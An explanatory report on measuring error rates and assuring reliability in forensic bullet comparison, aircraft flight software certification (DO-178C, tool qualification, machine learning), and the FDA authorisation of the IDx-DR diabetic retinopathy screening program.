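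Bullets from real shootings are often bent or broken, and earlier studies had not measured how well examiners cope with them. For *Accuracy and Reproducibility of Bullet Comparison Decisions by Forensic Examiners* (2024), Hicklin, Parks and colleagues gave 49 practising examiners 3,156 comparisons of bullets that varied in quality. Some comparisons paired two questioned bullets, as when police want to know whether one gun was used at two scenes. The researchers also tested whether hollow-point bullets led to different decisions from fully jacketed ones. The Bullet Black Box Working Group then considered what the results meant for casework and, in *Implications of the Bullet Black Box Study* (2025), made recommendations on laboratory procedures, training, proficiency tests and testimony.

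### What to do with "inconclusive"

These error rates all depend on how the researchers treat inconclusive answers. In the Ames study, examiners made 2,178 comparisons in which the known gun had not fired the questioned cartridge case. They reported 1,421 eliminations, 735 inconclusive results and 22 false identifications.

| Inconclusive answers count as | Calculation | Error rate |
|---|---|---|
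| Correct | 22 / 2,178 | 1.0% |
| Neither (left out) | 22 / (1,421 + 22) | 1.5% |
| Wrong | (22 + 735) / 2,178 | 34.8% |

Examiners argue that "inconclusive" is never a wrong answer, because an examiner who gives it claims nothing about the gun. A battered bullet may carry too few marks to support a conclusion. Many laboratories also forbid examiners to eliminate a gun when its class characteristics agree with the bullet's, so an examiner who suspects it is the wrong gun may have to answer "inconclusive". Maria Cuellar, a statistician at the University of Pennsylvania, replies in Undark's *Rifling Through the Evidence* that a student who wrote "inconclusive" in an exam would get no credit for it. In a study, an examiner can answer "inconclusive" to every hard problem and still get an excellent score.

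PCAST's preference for leaving out inconclusive answers suits a jury that has just heard an identification. The 34.8% figure is also useful, but calling it a false positive rate would be misleading because an inconclusive answer does not link anyone to a crime. It is better to give all the counts. At the rates in the Ames study, an innocent gun owner would have about a 65% chance of having the gun cleared, a 34% chance of an inconclusive answer, and a 1% chance of a false match.

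### Objections from statisticians and from the Justice Department

Some statisticians think even the better studies prove very little. Cuellar, Vanderplas and colleagues (2024), in *Methodological Problems in Every Black-Box Study of Forensic Firearm Comparisons*, reviewed 28 studies and concluded that error rates among firearms examiners remain unknown. In none of the studies had the researchers calculated in advance how many guns, examiners and samples they needed, or shown that their materials and participants were typical of casework. The Ames study, for example, used new pistols of a single make, so its results may not carry over to an old revolver. The participants are usually volunteers, who may be better examiners than their colleagues.

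Missing answers can also hide errors. Suppose 100 examiners receive test kits and 20 never return them. If the 80 who finish are wrong 1% of the time and the other 20 would have been wrong 5% of the time, the true rate is 1.8%, but the study reports 1%. Cuellar and colleagues found that some small studies had no missing data, but none of the others had used suitable statistical methods to handle the gaps.

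They object to the confidence intervals because the answers in these studies are not independent. Each examiner judges many samples, and many examiners judge samples from the same gun. In the Ames study, five examiners made nearly all the mistakes, so the outcome depended heavily on whether those five happened to volunteer. PCAST's upper bound of 2.2% comes from a formula that assumes independence, so it is probably too low.

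Cuellar herself told Undark that an unknown error rate is not necessarily a high one. Alicia Carriquiry, a statistician at Iowa State University, says that high-resolution microscopy and proper statistical methods give good results, so the marks do contain information. She says the weakness is that people evaluate them subjectively.

The Justice Department raised the opposite objection on the day the report came out, saying that PCAST had overlooked numerous suitable studies. PCAST asked it to name them, and in December 2016 the department replied that it had none to add. According to Kaminar, writing for an association of Texas prosecutors, the examiners' association AFTE accused PCAST of a "fundamental lack of understanding" of how much research the field had done.

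In a later statement, the Department of Justice attacked PCAST's criteria, objecting to its description of bullet matching as a kind of measurement. The department argued that a measurement, under the international vocabulary of metrology, produces a quantity, whereas examiners compare patterns by eye and report their conclusions in words. The department may be right about the vocabulary, but this has little bearing on the need for testing. A pregnancy test also gives its answer in words, and manufacturers still measure how often it is wrong before selling it.

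The department has a better argument about PCAST's list of requirements. It accepted each requirement as uncontroversial but found no authority for disregarding a study that fails to meet just one. Only three of more than 2,000 papers had met them all, two on fingerprints and one on firearms. PCAST had compared its approach to clinical trials, but the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) guidance it cited is explicitly non-binding. The FDA's definition of valid scientific evidence for medical devices also includes partially controlled studies, well-documented case histories and significant human experience with a device. The international standard for testing laboratories similarly lets each laboratory decide how to validate its methods.

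These sources support flexibility in how a test is designed, but give less support to doing without one. The same FDA definition excludes unsubstantiated opinions. When PCAST asked for comments, 26 parties responded. Many of the forensic organisations said that a subjective method could be validated in other ways, but according to PCAST none of them named one. One group suggested that forensic scientists were like doctors, who often treat patients based on experience. PCAST answered that a doctor acts with the patient's consent and for the patient's benefit, and that no law requires a doctor's every decision to rest on reliable principles and methods.

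The two sides disagree less about what examiners may tell a jury. The department forbids its examiners from claiming absolute certainty, a zero error rate, or a match "to the exclusion of all other sources". It still allows them to name a gun as the source.

### The neglect of false negatives

Most of this argument is about false identifications, because those can convict an innocent person. *The Neglected Error* (Cuellar, 2025) examines the opposite mistake, eliminating the gun that did fire the bullet. Only 45% of the 28 studies reported both kinds of error. Either error rate alone reveals little. For example, an examiner who eliminated every gun would have a false positive rate of zero but would never identify the right gun. PCAST's comparison of the firearms studies gave only the false positives.

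False negatives were more common than false positives in the FBI study. *Accuracy of comparison decisions by forensic firearms examiners* reports a false negative rate of 2.87% for bullets, about four times the false positive rate, and 1.87% for cartridge cases, about twice the false positive rate.

A wrong elimination can implicate an innocent person as well as let a guilty one go. Suppose police have the guns of the only three people who could have fired a shot. The examiner wrongly eliminates the gun that fired it, correctly eliminates another, and reaches no conclusion about the third. The third gun's owner is then the only suspect left, even though no one has matched that gun to the bullet.

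Examiners often treat eliminations as common sense when the class characteristics differ, but Cuellar gives evidence that they do not always agree on what those characteristics are. Of the examiners who explained their eliminations in one proficiency test, 80 cited differences in class characteristics, while 56 said these were the same and only the individual marks differed. She wants researchers to test eliminations as strictly as identifications. When the class characteristics agree, AFTE's guidance also makes an elimination harder to reach than an identification, because an elimination then requires detailed knowledge of the gun's history. This puts the defence at a disadvantage where a match would incriminate the defendant.

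### Abruquah and the blind tests in Houston

The Supreme Court of Maryland, the state's highest court, considered many of these studies in *Abruquah v. State* (2023). At Kobina Abruquah's murder trial, an examiner had testified without qualification that bullets from the scene came from Abruquah's revolver. The court ruled 4–3 that the trial judge should not have allowed this testimony, and ordered a new trial. The majority applied the *Daubert* factors, which Maryland had adopted in 2020. It accepted that examiners can reliably say whether the marks on a bullet are consistent with those from a particular gun, but not that the studies supported naming that gun as the source.

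The ruling is stricter than the Justice Department's policy, and it prevents examiners from claiming more than the studies show. But "consistent with" is vague, and a juror who hears it does not know whether ten or ten thousand other guns in the city would also be consistent.

In 2025, the Federal Judicial Center and the National Academies published the fourth edition of the *Reference Manual on Scientific Evidence*, an advisory guide for federal judges that includes a chapter on forensic comparison methods. According to Undark, some courts have kept firearms examiners from testifying before juries, while others follow precedent and let them testify.

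The latest dispute is whether examiners behave normally when they know they are being tested. In a 2022 survey, examiners said that about 20% of their casework ended inconclusively, whereas in some studies the share was above 50%. Since 2015 the Houston Forensic Science Center has checked the quality of its examiners' work by slipping mock cases into their ordinary casework. Examiners who spot a mock case win a gift card, and those who mistake a real case for a mock one pay the director a dollar.

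In 2025 Nicholas Scurich, a psychologist at the University of California, Irvine, published an analysis of the Houston results with the laboratory's director, Peter Stout, and others. Three of the 11 examiners had recognised some of the mock cases. When examiners knew a case was a test, they were 43.5% more likely to answer "inconclusive". Itiel Dror, a researcher on cognitive bias, wrote that this refuted the whole way researchers had conducted black-box studies.

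The effect of such behaviour on the error rate depends on the answers that examiners withheld. If the Ames examiners had been inconclusive in only 20% of the different-gun comparisons, about 300 more of their answers would have been definite. The false positive rate would have fallen from 1.5% to 1.3% if all of those answers had been correct eliminations, but doubled to 3% if one in ten had been a false identification. Nobody knows which assumption is closer to the truth, and the Houston data cannot show it.

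Dror's conclusion goes further than a study of 11 examiners in one laboratory can support. The mock cases that examiners recognised as tests were not a random selection, so they may have differed from the others. One examiner recognised a test because the gun smelled too old. Todd Weller, a forensic scientist, told Undark that comparing one laboratory's checks with national studies was "comparing apples to oranges", and that the paper had quoted his testimony without important context. The journal that published the paper has opened an investigation after receiving complaints.

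Stout himself doubts that the findings apply to all examiners in the United States, of whom he estimates there are about 900. Better evidence will be hard to get. Carriquiry says federal funders cancelled grants for this kind of research in 2024. Blind tests also need convincing fakes, so Stout's quality team has been trying to make bullets that look as though they have passed through a person and hit a wall.

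## Aircraft software: failures too rare to find by testing

Firearms examiners make enough mistakes for researchers to count them in a study of a few thousand comparisons, but the software that helps fly an airliner must be so reliable that engineers could test it for their whole careers without expecting to see one catastrophic failure. Aviation sets an unusually precise limit on how often such failures may occur, yet nobody can measure whether a new program meets it. Regulators approve new programs anyway, mainly on evidence about how people wrote and checked them.

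### How severity sets the threshold

Designers list what could go wrong with each function of the aircraft, such as the pilots' altitude display going blank or showing a wrong altitude. They grade each of these "failure conditions" by its effect on the aircraft and the people in it, and the grade determines how often the condition is allowed to occur. The US regulator, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), defines five grades in its guidance to manufacturers, *System Design and Analysis* (2024).

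| Grade | Typical effect | Highest allowed probability per flight hour |
|---|---|---|
| No safety effect | Inconvenience to passengers | No limit |
| Minor | Slightly more work for the crew | About 1 in 1,000 |
| Major | Much smaller safety margins, possibly injuries | About 1 in 100,000 |
| Hazardous | Serious or fatal injuries to a few people | About 1 in 10 million |
| Catastrophic | Several deaths, usually loss of the aircraft | About 1 in a billion |

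The numbers are guidelines for applying a regulation written in words. A catastrophic failure condition must be "extremely improbable", which means nobody expects it to happen during the entire working life of all aircraft of that type. The FAA does not accept a calculated probability of one in a billion as sufficient if experience suggests that the failure can happen. It also requires that no single failure can cause a catastrophe.

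The figure of one in a billion comes from Concorde. In the 1960s, British regulators put the rate of severe accidents at about one per million flight hours and roughly estimated that faults in aircraft systems caused a tenth of them. They decided that systems in a new design should cause less than one severe accident per 10 million hours. Checking this by adding up the probabilities of every hazard proved impractical, so they assumed that an aircraft had at most 100 catastrophic failure conditions and gave each an equal share of the total, or one in a billion per flight hour. The FAA adopted the approach in 1982 and has kept the numbers.

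The threshold rests on an old accident rate, a rough estimate and a convenient round number. Suppose that 1,000 aircraft of one type fly a total of 60 million hours. A failure condition exactly at the limit would occur 0.06 times on average, which fits the definition of "extremely improbable". If all 100 conditions were at the limit, the fleet would have an average of six catastrophes. The FAA says that the values are not targets for accident rates. It defends them on the grounds that aircraft designed with these numbers and the rule against single failures have been acceptably safe in service.

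Engineers can get hardware failures down to one per billion hours by combining parts. In an example based on one of the FAA's, a backup is broken, unnoticed, for one-thousandth of the time, and the main part fails once per million hours. If the failures are independent, the aircraft loses both at a rate of 1/1,000 × 1/1,000,000, or once per billion hours. Engineers can measure both rates in a reasonable time.

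### Why testing cannot reach one in a billion

Software does not wear out, so a fault is present from the first day and produces the same wrong output whenever exactly the same conditions recur. But nobody knows when a flight will next produce those conditions, so failures are still unpredictable and a program still has a failure rate. *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, a 1993 paper by the NASA engineers Butler and Finelli, examines whether testing can show that this rate is low enough.

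In their main example, a system may have at most a one-in-a-billion chance of failing during a 10-hour flight, which is ten times stricter than the FAA's hourly limit. A system that just met this requirement would fail once in 10 billion hours on average. Testing several copies at once shortens the wait for a failure.

| Copies on test | Expected time until the first failure |
|---|---|
| 1 | 1.14 million years |
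| 10 | 114,000 years |
| 100 | 11,400 years |
| 10,000 | 114 years |

At the FAA's limit, each of these test times would be a tenth as long. The rule of three gives an answer of the same order of magnitude, since 10,000 copies would need 34 years to complete three billion hours without a failure. Each copy needs its own flight computers and simulated flights, and Butler and Finelli thought the cost would rarely allow more than ten copies.

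Testing faster than real time works for systems that receive few inputs. If each test takes a tenth of a second, testers could finish in 16 days for a system that receives one input a month, and in about 16 months for one that receives an input a day. A flight-control system receives about ten inputs a second, so testing it would still take more than a million years. Testers also have to check whether each output was right, which can take longer than producing it.

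Programmers fix the faults they find in testing, so the program improves. A reliability growth model fits a curve to this improvement and extends it to predict future reliability. Butler and Finelli tried this with data from an earlier experiment. After programmers had removed one fault, one program failed on 98% of inputs. After three it failed on 0.26%, and after six on 0.08%. If the curve continued, the program would reach the required rate after 23 fixes, but the remaining faults would be so rare by then that finding the 23rd alone would take about 340,000 years. For five other programs, finding the last fault would take between 45,000 and 680,000 years.

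*The Problems of Assessing Software Reliability* (Littlewood, 2000) explains why fixing faults improves a program more and more slowly. Faults that cause frequent failures show up early, so each later fault takes longer to find and its removal improves the program less. In data from large IBM systems, about a third of the faults were so rare that each would appear only once in 5,000 years of running. A fix can also introduce a new fault, so for critical software Littlewood recommends counting only the failure-free running since the last fix as evidence of reliability.

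Another proposal copies the hardware engineers' method. Three teams write the same program separately, and the aircraft acts on the majority answer. If each version fails on one input in a million, independently of the others, at least two will fail together on about three inputs in a trillion. At one input a second, that is one failure in about 93 million hours. Butler and Finelli calculate that without independence, the rate could be anywhere from zero to about one failure in 93 hours.

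John Knight and Nancy Leveson tested the assumption that separately written versions of a program fail independently by running 27 versions on a million inputs. Versions failed together much more often than independence would predict. Programmers tend to make similar mistakes, as AI models do, and some inputs are harder than others for everyone. Suppose 1% of inputs are hard, and each version fails on a random tenth of those and on none of the easy ones. Each version then fails on one input in 1,000, so independence would predict that a given pair fails together on one in a million. The pair would actually fail together on 1% × 10% × 10% of inputs, or one in 10,000.

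Separate versions improve reliability, according to the experiments Littlewood cites, but engineers can't tell by how much. They would have to measure how often the versions fail together, which takes as long as testing a single extremely reliable program. If versions fail together once in 10 million hours, engineers could test them for 100 years, probably see no joint failure, and wrongly conclude that the versions are independent.

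### The same arithmetic in factories

Industrial safety equipment has less demanding limits. The international standard IEC 61508 divides safety functions, such as shutting down an overheating reactor vessel, into four safety integrity levels (SILs). Ladkin (2015), in *Some Practical Issues in Statistically Evaluating Critical Software*, calculated how many failure-free hours would support each level for equipment that operates continuously. The last column converts the hours for 95% confidence into years for one unit that never stops.

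| Level | Failure rate per hour below | Hours for 95% confidence | Hours for 99% confidence | Years for one unit (95%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SIL 1 | 1 in 100,000 | 300,000 | 460,000 | 34 |
| SIL 2 | 1 in 1 million | 3 million | 4.6 million | 342 |
| SIL 3 | 1 in 10 million | 30 million | 46 million | 3,420 |
| SIL 4 | 1 in 100 million | 300 million | 460 million | 34,200 |

A manufacturer can reach these totals with a popular product. With 10,000 units in use, it could collect the hours for SIL 3 in about four months. But Ladkin (2016) pointed out in *Practical Statistical Evaluation of Critical Software* that for flight control, collecting the data would take the fleet's whole working life.

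The operating record must cover enough hours, and its inputs must also match the future ones. Ladkin describes a customer who has 100 million failure-free hours for an operating system and wants to use it for a SIL 3 function. The exact sequence of inputs between switching a computer on and switching it off has probably never occurred twice, so the customer has no practical way to show that future inputs will resemble the past ones.

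Some programs have a maintenance mode, switched on by a particular combination of inputs, in which they stop performing their safety function. If that combination never came up in the old setting but occasionally does in the new one, the program's clean record is no guide to how safely it will run there. Programs can also depend on hidden conditions. One developer assured assessors that a program did not depend on GPS signals, but it soon stopped working properly when the assessors switched on a GPS jammer.

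IEC 61508 sets a failure rate for the whole safety function but not for its software, for which it instead recommends development methods. Ladkin and Littlewood (2015), in *Practical Statistical Evaluation of Critical Software*, find this odd, since the function cannot be more reliable than the software it depends on. They think demonstrating the software's reliability should be routine, but they knew of very few cases where anyone had done it.

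### What aviation checks instead

The FAA recognises that exhaustive testing of complex systems may be impossible, and lets manufacturers use "development assurance" instead. This means following a disciplined process that should prevent or catch mistakes, and that is stricter where a failure would do more harm. For software, the accepted process is a standard called DO-178C. It appeared in December 2011 and regulators recognised it in 2013 (Holloway, 2015, *Explicate ‘78*).

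The standard has five levels, which correspond to the grades of severity. An objective is something the developer must achieve and document, such as a review of the requirements.

| Level | Worst result of a software failure | Objectives | What the tests must exercise |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Catastrophic | 71 | Every condition within every decision |
| B | Hazardous | 69 | Every decision |
| C | Major | 62 | Every statement |
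| D | Minor | 26 | No coverage requirement |
| E | No safety effect | 0 | No coverage requirement |

One simplified requirement is that a warning must sound if the landing gear is up and the aircraft is below 500 feet. In requirements tracing, developers link it to the safety requirement it came from, the more detailed requirements below it, the lines of code that carry it out and the tests that check it. The links can be followed in both directions. A table like the sample one from LDRA, a company that sells testing tools, makes it easy to see which requirements have no test. Developers can also find code that isn't linked to any requirement, which is suspect because it does something nobody specified.

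Developers write the tests from the requirements and then record which parts of the code ran, usually by adding instructions to a copy of the program. This record, called structural coverage, shows which code the tests never reached, either because a test is missing or because the code should not be there.

The coverage requirements get stricter from level C to level A, which helps developers catch mistakes such as typing "or" instead of "and" in the landing-gear warning. Level C requires a test that runs the statement that sounds the alarm. A test with the gear up at 300 feet does this, and the alarm correctly sounds. Level B also requires a test in which the alarm stays silent, as it does with the gear down at 2,000 feet, so tests that meet either level can miss the mistake. Level A also requires tests showing that each condition can change the result by itself. One of these has the gear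 up at 2,000 feet, and developers find the mistake because the alarm sounds when it should be silent.

Independence is another safeguard. At level A, someone other than the author must verify 30 of the 71 objectives, compared with 18 at level B. This is meant to keep a programmer from unknowingly repeating a misunderstanding when testing their own code.

All this work shows that the program does what its requirements say, but the requirements can be wrong. Graydon and Holloway's *Planning the Unplanned Experiment* cites some evidence that errors in requirements are a bigger problem than errors in code. In the Boeing 737 MAX crashes of 2018 and 2019, which killed 346 people, flight-control software repeatedly pushed the nose down because of a false reading from one sensor. The software was doing what its designers had specified. Congress responded in 2020 with a law on aircraft certification.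 The FAA's 2024 guidance carries out the law's instruction that manufacturers clearly document failure modes and how quickly pilots respond to them.

### Is a good process evidence of a low failure rate?

Graydon and Holloway, both of NASA, observe that no objective in DO-178C directly measures safety, or even whether the software is correct. Airlines have an excellent record with software written to such standards, but the standards may not be the reason. Perhaps careful companies write good software and also comply with the standards. If so, a less careful company could complete the same paperwork and produce worse software. Graydon and Holloway consider it an unplanned experiment to rely on a standard without knowing whether it works.

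An earlier edition, DO-178B, sets no numerical limits on software errors and explains that no available method for setting them was trustworthy enough. Littlewood objects that readers will assume the recommended practices justify a claim of one failure in a billion hours. He accepts that good practice is necessary but sees no evidence that it is sufficient. Even if researchers knew the average failure rate of programs written in a certain way, an individual program could fail much more often.

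In *Evaluating the Assessment of Software Fault-Freeness*, Rushby (2014) gives a different account of what the process achieves. He proposes that following a standard gives assessors confidence that the program has no faults, which lets them cautiously predict that it will operate without failure. If they are 95% sure that a program has no faults, for example, there is at least a 95% chance that it will never fail, however many hours the fleet flies. This fits the regulation's wording better than an hourly failure rate does. But someone still has to justify the 95%, and Rushby presents the theory as one to test by experiment.

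Others would prefer smaller claims that people can check. Littlewood and Lorenzo Strigini showed in 1993 that if a system has run for 1,000 hours without failing and there is no other evidence, the chance that it will survive another 1,000 is only about even. Littlewood's example of a feasible claim concerns the software that shuts down the reactor at Sizewell B, a British nuclear power station. The software rarely has to act, so its reliability is expressed as the probability that it will fail each time it is needed.

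The original requirement at Sizewell was no more than one failure in 10,000 demands. After reviewing the development process, the tests and an unusually large analysis of the code, experts agreed that the evidence supported only one in 1,000. The owners re-examined the safety of the whole plant and found that this was enough, partly because the station also has a much simpler backup that uses no software. Showing a rate of one in 1,000 with 99% confidence takes about 4,600 demands without a failure, and showing one in 10,000 takes about 46,000. Researchers carried out a large statistical test of this kind after the plant had its licence.

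A simple backup also lets engineers make a stronger claim about the whole system. Suppose they can show that the main software fails once in 10,000 demands, and are 99% confident, perhaps from a mathematical proof, that the backup is perfect. If the main software's failures are independent of whether the backup is perfect, the whole system fails at most once in a million demands. Littlewood finds this kind of independence more plausible than independence between two complex programs.

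Leaving software out of reliability calculations can also direct attention to the wrong part. In *The Utility and Practicality of Quantifying Software Reliability*, Ashmore (2014) imagines a system that fails if part C fails, or if a program and its mechanical backup both fail. The backup fails with probability 1 in 100 and C with probability 1 in 100,000. If engineers give the program an absurdly low failure rate, as they often do with software, C looks like the weak point. But if the evidence only supports a failure probability of 1 in 100 for the program, it and its backup fail together with probability 1 in 10,000, ten times as often as C.

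Ashmore, who worked at a British defence laboratory, argues that estimates within a factor of ten are good enough to avoid such mistakes. To claim with 99% confidence that a program fails on fewer than one input in a million, testers need 4.61 million successful tests. At the speed of his test equipment, a 32-processor computer could run them in about eight minutes. For a program that runs continuously, a similar claim about failures per hour would take 4.61 million hours of testing, so he accepts that standards are unlikely to require the method.

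Aviation's record is good evidence that its engineers, standards and regulators together produce safe aircraft. It is weaker evidence about a new kind of software, since nobody knows which parts of the process make aircraft safe. Littlewood makes a similar point about expert judgment. Engineers who predicted that airliners would be safe were proved right in service, but equally competent engineers were wrong about the Ariane 5 rocket.

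### When a tool may replace a check

Developers of aircraft software use other software in their work, and DO-178C has a rule for when they may rely on it. A tool must be qualified if it eliminates, reduces or automates a step in the process and nobody independently verifies its output. The details are in a companion standard, DO-330.

The Forum for Aeronautical Software's *Tool Qualification Impacts* (2020) gives the example of a code generator, which turns engineers' diagrams into source code. Engineers don't have to qualify the generator if they review all of the code against the diagrams, but if they skip that review for level A software, the generator needs the strictest qualification. Compilers, which translate source code into instructions for the processor, usually don't need qualification because developers test the resulting program. By the same logic, an AI assistant that drafts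 flight code doesn't need qualification if developers fully verify the code.

A testing tool is less dangerous than a code generator because it can only miss a mistake that is already there, while a faulty generator can put a new one into the aircraft. Some testing tools carry an extra risk because developers use their results to justify dropping another check as well. For example, Rapita Systems, which sells testing tools, describes developers who test a model of the software and then do less checking of the code generated from it. The tool qualification level (TQL) depends on the kind of tool and the level of the software.

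| Software level | Tool could insert a mistake | Tool could miss a mistake and also justifies dropping another check | Tool could only miss a mistake |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | TQL-1 | TQL-4 | TQL-5 |
| B | TQL-2 | TQL-4 | TQL-5 |
| C | TQL-3 | TQL-5 | TQL-5 |
| D | TQL-4 | TQL-5 | TQL-5 |

A TQL-1 tool must meet 76 objectives, and its developer has to document how it was made. Most tools are TQL-5, which has only 14 objectives and doesn't require anyone to show how the tool was built. According to the Forum for Aeronautical Software, the tools used to make a TQL-1 to TQL-4 tool may also need qualification if nobody verifies their output.

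LDRA's *DO-330 Test tool qualification for aerospace applications* explains that DO-178C requires a qualified tool to provide at least as much confidence as the work it replaces. The standard doesn't set a fixed error rate. Qualification applies only to a specific aircraft system, so a company that buys a tool with its qualification documents still has to show that those documents fit its own use.

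### Machine learning in the cockpit

DO-178C works best when people can write down what each part of a program should do. A machine-learning system that finds the runway in a camera image learns its behaviour from examples instead. Training may set millions of numbers inside it, and engineers cannot trace any of them to a requirement. Structural coverage also loses most of its value, because a typical network does the same calculations on every image. One picture can exercise nearly all the code, even if the system mistakes a motorway for the runway.

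Regulators have responded by extending development assurance to the training data and the learning process. In its 2024 roadmap for AI safety assurance, the FAA distinguished systems that finish learning before entering service from those that keep learning in use, and favoured starting with lower-risk applications. In November 2025, the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) published detailed proposals for AI that assists people or works in a team with them. The standards bodies SAE International and EUROCAE formed a joint group to write a development standard for machine learning in aviation, numbered ARP6983 by SAE and ED-324 by EUROCAE.

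Freezing a system before it enters service at least ensures that the aircraft carries the version engineers tested. But engineers can learn less from reading the code, so they depend more on test results and face Butler and Finelli's problem again. Three million independent, realistic images without a mistake would support an error rate below one in a million per image. At ten images a second, a camera takes 36,000 an hour, so a system at that limit would still make a mistake about every 28 hours. Designers can use such a system only where a single wrong answer does little harm or where something else in the aircraft will catch the mistake.

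## Medical device approval: an eye-screening program and the pulse oximeter

In 2018 the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) authorised IDx-DR, a computer program that screens for an eye disease, although it had missed about one in eight of the patients it was supposed to find. That error rate would rule out most uses in a cockpit, but the disease usually develops slowly, and the people the program screens often see no eye specialist. The FDA judges a medical device by its purpose and the harm its errors could do, and these also determine how much evidence the manufacturer must supply.

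### Three routes to market

The FDA sorts devices into three risk classes. Class I contains simple products such as bandages. Most Class I products need no review before sale. Class II contains moderate-risk devices such as pulse oximeters, the fingertip clips that estimate how much oxygen is in the blood. Class III contains devices that keep people alive or could seriously injure them, such as pacemakers.

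A device's class depends on its intended use, which the manufacturer states in a sentence or two. Software that stores photographs of the eye for a specialist to read can do little harm by itself. If the manufacturer changes the intended use to reporting disease directly to a family doctor, mistakes can reach the patient without anyone catching them, and the FDA will want to know how often the software makes them.

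There are three main routes to market. Windecker, Baj and colleagues (2025), in *Generalizability of FDA-Approved AI-Enabled Medical Devices for Clinical Use*, counted how many of the 903 AI devices on the FDA's list in August 2024 had taken each one. (Two more were exempt from review.)

| Route | When it applies | What the manufacturer must show | AI devices |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clearance, or "510(k)" | A similar device is already legally on sale | The new device is substantially equivalent to the old one | 877 |
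| De Novo classification | The device is new in kind, with low or moderate risk | Its probable benefits outweigh its probable risks | 22 |
| Premarket approval | The device is in class III | The device itself is safe and effective | 2 |

In a clearance, the older device that a new one is compared to is called the "predicate". A De Novo decision creates a new category of device and sets rules, called special controls, that later products in the category must also meet. Competitors can then use the first product as a predicate.

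### The IDx-DR trial

Diabetes can damage the small blood vessels of the retina, the light-sensitive layer at the back of the eye. This condition, diabetic retinopathy, causes more than 24,000 Americans a year to lose some of their sight. Early treatment prevents much of the loss, but fewer than half of people with diabetes have their eyes examined as often as they should, according to *Pivotal trial of an autonomous AI-based diagnostic system* (Abràmoff, Lavin and colleagues, 2018).

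IDx-DR allows eye screening in the family doctor's office. A staff member takes two photographs of each eye, and software on the company's server returns one of three results: more than mild disease, no more than mild disease, or insufficient image quality. No specialist reads the photographs before the doctor acts on the result.

The trial enrolled 900 adults at ten primary care offices between January and July 2017. All had diabetes, and none had previously been diagnosed with retinopathy. The staff who operated the camera had never photographed an eye and received four hours of training. IDx, which made the program, paid for the trial, so an outside contractor locked the software before the trial began and kept IDx from accessing the software or the results until it ended.

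The researchers counted errors against a reference standard, the answer that a trial treats as true. A certified photographer used a second camera to take three-dimensional photographs that covered more than twice as much of each participant's retina, and also took a scan that measured the retina's thickness. Three experienced readers at a centre in Wisconsin then graded the photographs by majority vote, without knowing the program's answers. "More than mild" meant level 35 or higher on a standard severity scale, or swelling near the centre of the retina.

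The choice of reference affected the measured sensitivity. An almost identical program had a sensitivity of 97% in a laboratory study where the experts graded the same flat photographs that the software analysed. Flat photographs may not show swelling, so the experts and the software could both overlook it, and the study would not count it as a miss. *The Role of Artificial Intelligence in the Diagnosis and Management* reports that in a later Dutch study, IDx-DR's sensitivity was 91% under one grading system and 68% under another.

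The primary care trial produced these results:

| Measure | Had to exceed | Goal | Result | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity | 75% | 85% | 87.2% | 81.8–91.2% |
| Specificity | 77.5% | 82.5% | 90.7% | 88.3–92.7% |
| Participants with usable images | – | – | 96.1% | 94.6–97.3% |

The program detected 173 of the 198 participants with more than mild disease (87.4% sensitivity) and correctly passed 556 of the 621 without it (89.5% specificity). The published figures differ slightly because they come from a statistical model, which corrects the specificity for a change in recruitment. Partway through the study, the researchers began recruiting people with poorly controlled blood sugar to find enough cases.

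The 25 misses were mostly less advanced cases. The program found every participant at level 43 or higher, including all 16 with the most advanced form of retinopathy. But it found only 16 of the 19 cases of swelling at the centre of the retina that the thickness scan revealed.

It was also highly repeatable. In a separate test, three operators with two cameras photographed each of 24 people ten times, and for 23 of them every usable set of images produced the same answer.

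In the trial, about 73% of positive results and 96% of negative results were correct. But almost a quarter of the participants had the disease. In a clinic where only a tenth of patients had it, the same sensitivity and specificity would mean that about 48% of positive results and more than 98% of negative results were correct.

### Counting the people without a result

For 33 of the 852 participants with a reference grade, the staff could not get usable photographs, even after several attempts and eye drops to widen the pupils. Ten of the 33 had more than mild disease. (The FDA's summary of its decision, reprinted in Innolitics' *IDx-DR*, gives the number of unreadable cases as 38 in one passage.)

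The main results leave out people whose images were unreadable, much as some firearms studies leave out inconclusive answers. If unreadable images counted as misses, sensitivity would be 173 out of 208, or 83%. But under the labelling, doctors should retest these patients or send them to an eye specialist. Counting them all as referrals raises sensitivity to 88% and lowers specificity to 86%. This is the fairest calculation for a clinic that follows those instructions, but it overstates sensitivity at clinics that don't.

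Another 40 participants had no reference grade. The program would still have passed if it had been wrong about all of them. Abràmoff and colleagues calculated that its sensitivity in that case would have been 80.7%, with a lower confidence limit of 76.7%.

Of the 73 people left out of the analysis for either reason, nearly half had a clouded lens or one that could not be graded, compared with a tenth of the others. Black participants made up 47% of this group but 28% of those analysed. The paper reports no significant difference by race, but chance would produce a gap that wide only about once in 1,000 trials. The program may not be responsible for the gap, since more than half of the 73 were left out because they lacked a reference grade, not because the software gave no answer. Among the people analysed, the program's accuracy did not differ significantly by race, though with 198 cases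 in all, the trial could have missed a moderate difference.

### Where the thresholds came from

The table has two thresholds for each measure. To succeed, the trial had to show with high confidence that sensitivity was above 75% and specificity above 77.5%. The researchers hoped for 85% and 82.5%, and used these higher figures to work out how many people to enrol. But the paper's abstract and the FDA summary both present the higher figures as the ones the program had to beat.

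The confidence interval for sensitivity extends down to 81.8%, so the trial established that sensitivity was above 75% but not that it was above 85%. If the true sensitivity were 84%, roughly one trial in ten would still produce a result as good as this one. For specificity, the whole confidence interval was above its higher threshold.

IDx discussed the numbers with the FDA in advance. Abràmoff and colleagues justify them only by saying that they reflected "anticipated enrollment numbers, and pre-specified regulatory requirements", and the FDA summary uses nearly the same words. Neither document estimates how many people would lose their sight at a sensitivity of 75% or explains why 70% would have been too low.

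A better defence is a comparison with doctors. In three earlier studies, ophthalmologists who examined the eye directly found 33%, 34% and 73% of the cases identified by the same severity scale. The program's 87% compares well with those figures, but the earlier studies had different patients, and the trial did not test ophthalmologists against the program.

The FDA considered the consequences of each kind of error. A false positive sends a patient to a specialist, whom people with diabetes should see every year anyway. A false negative delays treatment, but retinopathy progresses slowly and a later test may catch it. The FDA added that annual eye examinations would find the disease in some of the missed patients. That safeguard is weakest for the patients IDx-DR is meant to help, the majority of people with diabetes who don't go to those examinations regularly.

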